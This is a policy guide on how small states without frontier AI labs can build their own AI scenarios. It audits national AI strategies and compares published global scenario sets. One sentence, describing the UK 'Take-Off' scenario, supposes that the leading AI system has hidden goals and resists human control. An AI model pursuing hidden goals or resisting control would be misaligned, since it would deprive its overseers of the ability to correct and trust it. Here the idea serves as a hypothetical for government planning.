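# How small states without frontier AI labs can build their own advanced AI scenarios

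## Why small states need AI scenarios of their own

An AI scenario is a coherent account of one plausible way that artificial intelligence could develop and how that would affect a country's economy and government. Governments write scenarios to test their plans. The best-known AI scenarios describe the world as a whole, or the United States and China, where the leading developers are. A small state, by contrast, has to plan around the pace of AI progress, the price of the best models and the rules on who may use them, none of which it controls.

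A small state here means a country of fewer than 10 million people, the threshold used by the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum in 1992. *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 108 members at all levels of development, more than half of the UN. The threshold is loose in practice, since Senegal and Zambia now have well over 10 million people each and still appear among the members in the ministry's *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026).

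### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, and a frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops such models. Customers mostly use these models over the internet, so the lab, or the government with authority over it, can cut off their access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers set during training), so anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it without the developer's help.

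Training produces an AI model, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Both need compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute before the model can do anything useful, while inference can start small and grow with demand.

A scenario also differs from a forecast and a strategy. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability attached, and it can eventually be checked against events. "There is a 60% chance that open-weight models will be less than a year behind the frontier at the end of 2028" is a forecast. A scenario assumes one outcome, such as the gap having grown to three years, and works out the consequences, including which ministries would pay more and which exporters would lose orders. It has to be plausible and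 consistent, but it can be useful even if it never comes true. A strategy is a set of decisions about what the government will buy, fund, regulate or teach. Governments write scenarios to find out early whether a strategy that looks sensible under the most likely forecast would do badly if something less likely happened.

### The cost of a frontier model

The example state is an invented country with 2 million people, 1 million workers, 50,000 public officials and a GDP of €60 billion. Could it train its own frontier model?

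The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because chips keep improving. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower cost growth over a longer period, at 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.1. It used amortised cost, which charges each training run only for its share of the hardware's working life. If that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

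The fastest of these rates may overstate recent growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's model database up to July 2026 to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. Labs disclose little about their biggest runs, so the database could be missing some, and a planner should probably use both rates.

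For the example state, frontier training soon becomes very expensive at either growth rate. Suppose a frontier run costs €300 million today, or 0.5% of the state's GDP. If the cost doubles every year, a run three years from now will cost €2.4 billion, or 4% of GDP. If it grows 3.5-fold every year, that run will cost €12.9 billion, or 21% of GDP. Each run also produces only one model, which the leaders will overtake within months.

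The amortised figure also leaves out most of what a newcomer would have to buy. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size at the frontier this year, at $3 billion to $5 billion, with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. At $1.165 to the euro, that is between 4% and 7% of the example state's GDP. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion, or 57% of GDP. The chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. A newcomer would also need researchers, whom a country of 2 million does not have and could not easily hire. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that five American competitors will probably make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, ten times the example state's annual GDP.

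A small state can still train a model. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, a determined state can always build last year's model. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the adapted version does this job better than one of Meta's Llama models, though Apertus itself performs below the frontier. About two-thirds of the national models that governments have had trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

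The United Arab Emirates, slightly too large to count as a small state, shows how much a country can achieve in AI with exceptional wealth. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has produced a family of open-weight models. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it still depends on American chips and has accepted American export conditions to get them. They see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

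### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about three-quarters and China's at 15% as of May 2025. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* opens with the combined figure that writers on this subject often give, 90%, and its footnote leads back to Epoch AI's estimate. That estimate rests on thin data from Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a database that covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity and that Epoch AI no longer maintains.

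Newer research uses customs records to track the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share seems to be rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

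So the two countries' combined share is nearer 82% than 90%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Other governments can count on less than that, because a data centre in one country may belong to a company from another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, count only 32 countries that host any data centres built for AI.

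### Small states and middle powers

Most of the writing on countries without frontier labs concerns "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition. It defines an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but influences how others use and regulate frontier models, because it is a large market, its neighbours copy its laws, or it takes part in international negotiations. A country counts as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France, home to Mistral AI, and Canada, home to Cohere, do not meet this test.

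Small states meet one half of this definition. They too must govern models that foreign companies build, and they cannot license or tax those companies as a home government could. Most of them lack the influence that the other half requires.

Writers use the term "middle power" inconsistently. GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way forward* (2026) treats Singapore, with some 6 million people, as a middle power, and Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, applies the label to "major, small and non-great powers" together. But most of the advice in this literature assumes a country like Japan, and small states differ from Japan in much more than population.

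The first reason is market size, which affects whether companies offer their products in a country at all. Leicht argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that frontier companies may stop offering their full range of products in a country with no strong, profitable sector that uses AI, especially if serving it means extra costs for legal compliance or local adaptation. These costs are almost as high for a small country as for a large one. If a company must spend €5 million a year to support a country's language and satisfy its regulator, that comes to 10 cents per person in a country of 50 million and €2.50 per person in the example state of 2 million. A small member of the European Union avoids part of this problem because many rules apply across the EU market, but companies must still support its language.

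Bargaining power is harder to measure. Europe, Japan and South Korea, the middle powers Brookings has in mind, make lithography machines, memory chips and semiconductor materials that the American industry needs. Chatham House, which recommends strategies for such countries in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), points to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Few small states have anything comparable. At the *Forum of Small States Reception*, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan (2024), told the members that big states can go their own way and impose their will, and that "none of us here have that option". A commentary from RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, is more hopeful, arguing that a small state can make itself harder to coerce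 by holding an important position in the AI supply chain, through infrastructure, capital or talent. That is plausible for Singapore, but it would be difficult for a country that starts with none of the three.

The number of officials matters more than the literature tends to suggest. A government has to read the same contracts, evaluate the same models and follow the same foreign regulations whether it serves 2 million people or 50 million. If one official in a thousand works on AI, the example state has 50 people to do all this work, while a country of 50 million with the same proportion of officials has 1,250.

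Small economies also depend more on trade, since a small home market cannot support every industry. They import more of what they use and export more of what they make, often from a few industries. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that for small, open economies that depend on digital services, losing access to advanced models could hurt competitiveness as much as security.

A small state therefore needs to check that evidence about middle powers fits its own case before relying on it. Much of the best evidence is about middle powers, and the AI Playbook for Small States is one of the few exceptions. Some findings carry over unchanged, such as what a model can do or what a chip costs on the world market. Estimates expressed as a share of jobs or output can carry over once the small state has reweighted them by its own occupations and industries. Advice that depends on a country's size mostly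 does not carry over. Brookings, for example, wants governments to use public purchasing to provide anchor customers for home-grown AI, in a programme costing several hundred billion dollars. The example state could join such a programme but is too small to anchor it.

### Why a global scenario does not transfer

Even a very good global scenario leaves a government with most of the work to do, because the same event affects countries differently. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam, a much larger country, holds one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. A slump in chip demand would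 probably hurt company profits in Switzerland and factory jobs in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of position proves that the government controls anything.

Because of these differences, the same development in a global scenario can harm one small state and benefit another. Suppose AI halves the world price of routine software and back-office work, and consider two countries that each have the example state's GDP of €60 billion. The first exports €3 billion of these services a year. If the volume stays the same, it loses €1.5 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, which is enough to cause a recession. The second imports €1.2 billion of them a year and saves €600 million, or 1% of GDP.

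How badly a country is hit also depends on its AI suppliers. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export-control order, ministries that had built everything on those models would have had no fallback, unlike those that kept an open-weight model on their own machines. Public finances then determine how long the damage lasts. A government with low debt can pay for retraining in the year that jobs disappear, while a heavily indebted one may have to cut other spending first, just as its tax revenue falls. A global scenario can supply the event and its date, but a country needs its own trade, payroll and budget figures to estimate the size of the loss and who would bear it.

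## What existing national AI strategies assume

Most governments that want an AI scenario already have part of one in their national AI strategy. The strategy sets targets, such as a share of firms using AI by 2030, and every target depends on events abroad that the government does not control. Strategies rarely list these conditions, but together they amount to a scenario, usually one in which good models remain available to buy, stay affordable and keep improving at a speed the country can handle. An assumption audit recovers that scenario from the text so that planners can see which policies depend on it.

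### How to audit a strategy

The five assumptions to look for in any national AI strategy concern model access, price, pace of progress, compute and jobs. Suppose the example state sets a target that all 50,000 of its public officials will use an AI assistant by 2030. A suitable model must still be available in the country, at a price the government can afford. The model must be good enough at officials' work in the national language, which may require further progress, and there must be enough computing power to run it. The government also needs a plan for the staff whose work the assistant takes over.

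The next step is to suppose that each assumption fails. At €20 per official per month, the assistants cost €12 million a year. If the version worth having costs €200, they cost €120 million a year, or 0.2% of GDP, and the finance ministry will probably limit them to some of the staff. The government would then miss its target because of price alone, even though the models were still on sale.

The damage from losing access depends on whether the government has cut posts because of the assistants. If the assistants save a tenth of officials' time, they do the work of 5,000 people. A government that kept those 5,000 posts would work more slowly during an outage, as it did before it bought the assistants, but one that cut them would be short of 5,000 people and could not hire them back in a month. So the audit has to cover the savings a government plans to make once it meets the target, even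 though those savings may appear in the budget and not in the AI strategy.

A national strategy can overestimate or underestimate the pace of AI progress. If progress is slower than expected, the government may redesign services around AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that never become reliable enough. If it is faster, AI assistants may be doing whole jobs by 2028, and a training programme designed in 2026 will have taught people to use tools that no longer exist.

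The last step of the audit is to check whether the strategy includes a fallback that specifies who would act if an assumption failed, with what money and on what evidence. Acknowledging the risk is not enough. A missing fallback isn't necessarily an oversight, because some targets would barely be affected if the assumption failed.

Adoption targets need particular care because they measure only use. A country can meet a 75% adoption target with every firm relying on the same foreign model, and become more vulnerable as a result. The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), an opinion piece by Roy Ka-Wei Lee, makes this point about Singapore. Writing after Anthropic's June withdrawal, Lee imagines a bank customer overseas whose AI assistant stops working halfway through checking a suspicious transaction.

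### Singapore's Economic Strategy Review

Singapore launched its Economic Strategy Review in August 2025, with five committees of ministers, executives and union leaders. They released 32 recommendations in May 2026 and the full report in June. The review is unusually good material for an audit because it covers the whole economy, including plans for AI alongside those for energy, food and trade.

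The review assumes that Singapore does not need to build the biggest model or host the largest data centres. Its goal is for the country to be a trusted place to develop, test and use AI products. National "missions" in manufacturing, finance, healthcare and logistics will set problems for industry to solve. A small group of leading companies, the "Champions of AI", will get help to rebuild their whole business around AI, as examples for other firms. The government will also support 10,000 small and medium-sized firms over three years and train 100,000 workers to use AI in their professions, starting with law and accounting. In 2024, only 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms reported using AI, against 62% of large ones.

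All of this depends on foreign labs continuing to sell capable models to Singapore. The champions would lose most if the labs stopped, since a company that has redesigned all its operations around AI cannot easily go back. Smaller firms are more sensitive to price. The review describes a chain of Chinese-medicine clinics that bought an AI customer-service system with a 50% grant. If the price of such a system doubled, the clinics and the state would each pay twice as much.

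The review's growth figures partly show its assumption about pace. It quotes the trade ministry's expectation of 2–3% growth a year over the next decade, a range that excludes both an AI boom and a long slump, and argues that Singapore can reach the upper end. The review also expects technology workers to move from writing code to directing AI agents, which requires the agents to keep improving, though it does ask the government to revise its strategy as capabilities change. It lists compute among the resources that Singapore should assemble to attract AI companies, which assumes that Singapore will be able to get the chips.

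The review is much less optimistic about jobs. It accepts that the same growth will no longer create as many, and recommends "career bridges" that move people out of threatened occupations before layoffs. For example, a data-entry clerk could move into a job as a patient service executive at a hospital. Employers must currently notify the government within five working days of telling staff they will lose their jobs, and the review recommends earlier notice. It also recommends opening temporary income support to more people who earned above the current limit of S$5,000 a month. If AI proves more disruptive than expected, the review says the government should consider "more structural changes" so that workers share in the gains.

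That deserves credit as planning for disruption, but the review doesn't specify those changes or the level of unemployment that would trigger them. The existing programmes may also be too small. Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, which subsidise wages while people retrain for a new occupation, made a little over 6,000 placements in 2025. If AI displaced 30,000 people a year who needed this kind of help, the programmes would have to grow about fivefold.

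The resilience chapter treats foreign supply differently from the AI chapter, as the measures it describes all assume that a foreign supplier may fail. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from natural gas, all of it imported, so the review recommends larger fuel reserves and more suppliers. A second liquefied gas terminal will raise import capacity by half by 2030. When the recent Middle East crisis disrupted gas from Qatar, a state-owned buyer set up in 2025 began buying replacement gas. For food and industrial supplies, the review recommends diversification, substitution and stockpiling, along with agreements like those Singapore already has with New Zealand and Australia to keep essential goods moving in a crisis.

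### Kenneth Tiong's objection

Kenneth Tiong, an MP for the opposition Workers' Party, wanted the government to apply the same reasoning to AI. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* reports his critique, published on 14 May 2026, the day after the recommendations came out. Tiong, who declared an interest as a director of a company that makes AI applications, argued that the review treats frontier AI as something Singapore can always buy. If that is wrong, all three tiers of the plan are at risk, from the champions down to the small firms.

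Tiong pointed to existing restrictions. One major AI coding tool was unavailable in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and developers had released some advanced security models only to selected American firms. These examples show that labs withhold products by country and by customer, but not how likely they were to withhold them from Singapore, which is on far better terms with Washington than China is. Anthropic's withdrawal a month later was much stronger evidence.

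The other half of the objection is about price. Tiong pays about US$200 a month for an AI coding subscription and suspects that the developer sells it below cost, much as ride-hailing companies once used investors' money to keep fares low. If prices rose to cover costs, only large companies could afford the best tools. Giving a US$200 subscription to each of the 100,000 workers Singapore plans to train would cost US$240 million a year. Most lawyers and accountants could probably manage with something cheaper, and the review includes no promise of premium tools. Price matters more for the jobseekers and freelancers Tiong also had in mind, because they have no employer to pay for their tools.

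Tiong endorsed four responses, drawing on work by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment:

- strengthen cyber and biological security, so that the United States has less reason to withhold models
- build data centres, to ease the shortage of computing power
- offer large cloud companies good terms for building in the region, in return for contractual guarantees of access to frontier models
- keep some independent capacity to develop AI.

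Tiong thinks Singapore is strongest on the third response, because data centres need water for cooling and Singapore is a leader in recycling it. But a contract binds a company, not the government that controls its exports, so a guarantee from Anthropic would hardly have prevented the June withdrawal. Only the fourth response still helps once access is lost.

*Singapore's AI strategy risks becoming a consumption plan, not a capability plan* (2026), a commentary in The Online Citizen from the same week, agreed about access but defended the idea of champions and called Singapore's position as a trusted hub a real advantage.

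The objection largely holds for the June report too. The AI chapter contains no plan for losing access to models or for a sharp rise in their price. The resilience chapter comes closer, but it doesn't offer a plan either. It recommends that the government reassess dependencies it used to find acceptable, and it lists "digital dependencies" among them, though the shorter version in the executive summary omits the phrase. Tiong's claim that the review's resilience thinking stops short of AI therefore needs only a small correction.

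Turning them into one would not take much. Diversification could mean contracts with labs in more than one country. Substitution could mean an open-weight model that ministries and banks have already tested as a replacement. A rough equivalent of stockpiling would be to download model parameters and install chips in advance, since a foreign government can't easily take back either.

### The government's reply and later policy

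After the June withdrawal, Tiong asked the government in a parliamentary question whether Singapore needs continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure it and, if it isn't needed, how far behind the frontier would be acceptable. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), replied in writing on 7 July. It said that frontier models help with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses make up a small share of demand and capable models are already available for most others. It added that export controls and geopolitics will continue to shape access, so Singapore should make the most of the access it can get. Singapore will also work with several providers and argue for an open AI ecosystem in international forums.

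This answer is better than the one in the strategy because it makes the government's assumption explicit. It is also plausible, since most office work in Singapore does not need the world's best model, and restrictions would do less harm to a country that can manage with the second-best.

But a small share of demand can matter a great deal, most obviously in cybersecurity, where attackers may have the best models even if defenders do not. Using several providers protects against the failure of one company, but much less against an order from Washington if most of the providers are American. Models that count as capable today may not in three years, when a Singaporean bank could be competing with foreign banks that have much better ones. The ministry also did not specify an acceptable lag, which Tiong had explicitly asked for. With a figure such as 12 months, the government could measure the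 gap and know when to act.

Ministers have since become more active on access. In October, AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier developers. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said they wanted more transparency and co-operation on future AI threats. This looks like a step towards what Tiong had urged in Parliament in May, when he said Singapore should engage these companies as seriously as it engages other countries. On the same day, CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reported that the government would use such models to defend against AI-enabled attacks. That strategy makes continued access more important for cybersecurity, one of the two areas where the July reply had said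 frontier models help.

New American rules from November require companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for export licences for advanced computing chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, gave an assurance that legitimate businesses would keep their access. However, Washington grants the licences, so Singapore can negotiate over them but cannot guarantee the result. In MTI's *Written reply to PQ on impact from countries' restrictions on export*, the trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Parliament that the government had not seen export constraints hold back Singapore's deep-tech companies. That is useful evidence about the past, but it is of little help in predicting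 how the new licences will work.

The domestic plan has meanwhile gone ahead. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) reports that the finance missions will cover financial crime, access to financing and safe transactions by AI agents. The last would have agents handling money, so an outage would do more harm as the mission succeeded. Singapore's policy has moved towards bargaining for access while its dependence on that access grows.

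### Ireland's digital and AI strategy

Ireland published its National Digital and AI Strategy 2030 in February 2026. eolas Magazine's *Becoming a global AI hub* describes a plan with 20 objectives and 90 deliverables to make Ireland a global leader in applied AI. The government wants all key public services to be online by 2030, with 90% of their use taking place online. It also plans to support AI training for all public servants from 2026.

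The public-service targets depend very little on AI. A government can put a tax form or a licence application online with ordinary software, and it would still work if every frontier lab left the market. The strategy also keeps offices and phone lines open so that people who cannot or do not want to use the internet are not excluded. These would also help in an outage, provided that enough staff remained to run them.

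The business targets are more exposed to changes in the price and availability of AI tools. Over half of Ireland's large enterprises use AI, compared with a much lower share of small ones, and the strategy tries to close the gap with advice, sector champions and services that let firms test a product before they invest. That approach assumes that small firms hold back mainly because they lack knowledge or confidence. It would do little to help if a tool became too expensive or its developer stopped selling it in Ireland. Such a withdrawal is less likely in Ireland than in most small states, because Ireland belongs to the EU market and English-language models need no translation.

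Ireland plans to develop its own high-performance computing and take part in EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme. Sharing spreads the cost, but the machines still need imported chips. The strategy also acknowledges that data centres in Ireland compete for limited electricity and grid connections, and it relies on a separate action plan for large energy users to address this.

Ireland takes disruption to jobs seriously. The government estimates that 63% of employment is in occupations exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with many of the tasks. This is not an estimate of job losses. The strategy promises more retraining, especially for young workers and women, and a National Skills Observatory to track changes in the labour market. Another observatory will provide real-time data on how businesses are adopting AI. The observatories could warn the government early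 that its assumptions were failing, if someone decides in advance which findings should lead to a change of policy.

The account in eolas Magazine includes no fallback for losing access to models. The closest measure is a planned National AI Cyber Risk Assessment, prompted by the growing use of AI in critical systems. Cyber assessments usually deal with attacks, but this one could easily also cover what would happen to each critical system if the supplier switched the model off.

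### The AI Playbook for Small States

Few small states have Singapore's money or Ireland's place in the EU. For the rest, the main collective guide is the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) compiled with Rwanda for members of the Forum of Small States. It collects examples from members and groups its advice under four headings: skills and infrastructure, AI use in business and government, trust, and international co-operation.

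Much of the advice is sensible for a government with few specialists. A small state should pick a few priority industries, start with pilot projects in public services, and use its existing laws on privacy and misinformation before writing new ones. It can use open-source tools to test AI systems and share the cost of expertise with other countries. Small firms can try out AI in "sandboxes" without the risks of full deployment.

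The Playbook does not consider the loss of access to foreign models, or a rise in their price. It notes that a large variety of proprietary and open-source models is available, and bases its advice on that. The assumption of continued access is clearest in its advice on compute, which is that governments might build dedicated data centres for uses such as national security, while cloud services are "a flexible and cost-effective alternative" for anything less sensitive. This sorts systems by how secret their data is. A government worried about access would also have to sort them by how long it could do without them. For example, losing a hospital appointment system would cause problems within hours, even though the system may hold nothing that matters to national security.

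The document gives rapid progress little more attention. It recognises that AI is changing fast and will alter many jobs, and it promises updates as a "living document". Updates help when change takes years, but much less when a government has weeks to respond. In fairness, the document collected good practice in September 2024, when AI agents could do far less than now and nobody had yet withdrawn a frontier model worldwide. A new edition could add a chapter on continuity of supply and keep the rest.

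One of the Playbook's examples touches on dependence. In the first half of 2024, Finland's transport and communications ministry tested generative AI for drafting legislation, using the EU Data Act as material. The project evaluated and used only Finnish language models, and the Playbook credits it with strengthening Finland's strategic autonomy. Domestic models may well be worse than frontier models, but a ministry can learn how much worse by testing them on real work.

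### Estonia, Rwanda, Mauritius and Papua New Guinea

The Playbook also describes plans from countries with very different incomes. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, has the most measurable targets. By 2030 it wants the whole public sector and 75% of the private sector to use AI, and 80% of society to have basic AI and data skills. The private-sector target depends on AI products that small firms can afford and that work in Estonian.

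Estonia's plan for training public employees works best if AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2024, or if it becomes so easy to use that training hardly matters. Estonia trains 10% of these employees each year. From 2024 through 2030, that would reach 70% of them only if nobody took a course twice, while the deployment target is 100%. Someone trained in 2024 would have learned about tools that were six years old by the deadline.

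Estonia's economic ministry states in the Playbook that small states often lack high-performance computing, and it wants countries to make what they build open-source and reusable across borders. Open-source software gives Estonia some protection on access and price, since nobody can withdraw software it already holds, but an open-source application may still send its requests to a foreign model.

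Rwanda has more than 10 million people, but it co-wrote the Playbook and shares many of the same constraints. Its national AI policy puts skills first, and a related programme aims to teach digital skills to more than 5 million citizens. In healthcare, where Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, chatbots guide call-centre nurses through questions that identify the most urgent cases. If the chatbots failed, the nurses could still take calls, though more slowly, as long as Rwanda kept enough nurses and they stayed in practice. A failure would do much more harm if the health ministry had used the time saved to expand the service without hiring, because there would then be more patients than the nurses could handle alone.

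Mauritius shows how little a country may depend on frontier AI. Its sugar-cane authority flies drones over the fields to detect problems, and AI combines images with sensor readings to find plants under stress. A farming app gives advice on sowing and irrigation. Such systems can usually run on small specialised models, so losing access to a frontier chatbot would probably have little effect on cane farming. The failure of the company that maintains the app is a bigger risk for Mauritius, and a strategy focused on frontier AI could easily miss it.

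Papua New Guinea is at an earlier stage. Its technology department plans to start with land management while investing in the policies, laws and technology that AI will need. Starting with a single use keeps cost and dependence low, but the plan is vulnerable if other countries adopt AI quickly. If the first project takes several years, foreign competitors may by then have used AI to undercut the country's exporters or service firms, even if its government has imported very little AI.

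The table lists the assumptions for all six countries. The last four rows draw on short descriptions from 2024, so "no provision" in those rows means only that the Playbook mentions none.

| Country | Model access | Price | Pace of progress | Compute | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Labs keep selling capable models; several providers offer enough protection | Small firms can pay, with grants | Growth stays at 2–3% a year; agents keep improving; government revises its plans | Chips keep arriving, now subject to US licences | Growth creates fewer jobs; plans for severe disruption, without a trigger |
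| Ireland | Firms can buy what they need; offline public services remain | Advice and trials are enough to bring small firms in | Slow enough for a plan to 2030; observatories track change | National and European machines suffice; electricity is the limit | 63% of employment exposed; retraining can keep up |
| Estonia | Products work in Estonian; open-source software gives some protection | Three-quarters of the private sector can afford AI | Training 10% of officials a year is fast enough | Partners make up for what Estonia lacks | Broad AI skills prepare people for change |
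| Rwanda | Health chatbots stay available; nurses can continue without them | Public health budgets can cover the service | Basic digital skills stay useful | No provision | AI supports scarce staff and does not replace them |
| Mauritius | Specialised farming tools stay available; little need for frontier models | Farmers can afford the tools | Gradual improvement is enough | Modest needs | No provision |
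| Papua New Guinea | Suitable tools exist for land management | No provision | Time to begin with one use and expand later | No provision | No provision |

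## Choosing global AI trajectories to start from

After an audit, a government knows which of its assumptions could fail. It then needs a description of a world in which they do, and it can borrow most of that from published scenarios. The UK government consulted more than 70 experts for its first set of AI scenarios, more people than the example state employs on AI. Borrowing is difficult because published scenarios mix claims about the technology, which hold everywhere, with consequences for the country that produced them.

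### The UK's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the fullest official set of scenarios. It revises a set the Office made in 2023. Both use morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of a few uncertain factors and removing the combinations that make no sense.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* uses five factors chosen in 2023: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each factor has two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations.

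The analysts then checked whether each outcome could occur together with each outcome of the other factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 judgements to make. If two outcomes cannot occur together, the analysts can discard the 8 of the 32 five-factor combinations that contain both. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

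A small state borrowing these scenarios should look most closely at the vote, which removed eight worlds that had passed the analysts' checks for coherence and plausibility. Experts advising a country of nearly 70 million people could easily leave out a world that would alarm a small state.

For the 2026 edition, the Office split labour displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI and what happens to their workers are separate questions. It also replaced the two-ended axes with scales from 1 to 5. A score of 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of June 2026, so the scales leave out a complete standstill. Six factors on five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to check one by one, and the Office relied on research and expert judgement to arrive at these five:

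| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability column has only three values, one for each trajectory. On the slow trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. On the middle one, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can finish work that would take an experienced person a month or longer. On the fastest, it outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

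Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slow trajectory. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market goes through a correction, and job losses remain mostly limited to junior staff. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly catch up with the best models. AI becomes cheap, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. But attackers also get powerful tools and generally stay ahead of defenders.

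The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, employers automate most jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. A government therefore cannot predict its unemployment rate from a capability forecast alone.

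In Take-Off, AI research becomes largely automated and progress accelerates sharply from 2029. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. Members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. New Zealand belongs to the alliance, but almost every other small state would have to wait for the public release. The leading system also has hidden goals and resists human control.

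All five scenarios leave out any new UK government policy, so that departments can use them to test policies. Suppose a scenario already included a successful retraining scheme for accountants. A minister who tested a retraining scheme against it would find few unemployed accountants and conclude that the scheme was unnecessary. A small state should leave its own policies out for the same reason.

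The UK scenarios omit a combination that small states particularly need, powerful AI with low adoption. Every scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of at least 4. The Office concedes that the missing combination is possible, especially if access is heavily constrained. The danger is obvious for a country that hosts no frontier lab, because its firms could be left with older models while AI transforms its competitors.

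### Carnegie's matrix and the frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, starts from the position of countries without frontier labs. It uses only two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is how far the best models outperform open-weight models and other cheap substitutes. Combining the two gives four worlds.

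Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. They learn to block distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best models. Allied government agencies may get some access, but the public gets very little.

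In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the premium is small. Everyone, including a country's competitors, can get nearly the best AI, so the danger is reorganising too slowly. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium is large. The best models stay well ahead and access to them depends on money and politics, but a government has some time to negotiate. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is also slow, but cheap models are almost as good as the best, so a country gains mainly by using them well.

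The UK scenarios omit two of these four combinations: slow progress with a large premium, and the fastest progress with a small one. A small state that borrowed only the UK set would therefore miss both Tiered Access and Transform or Die.

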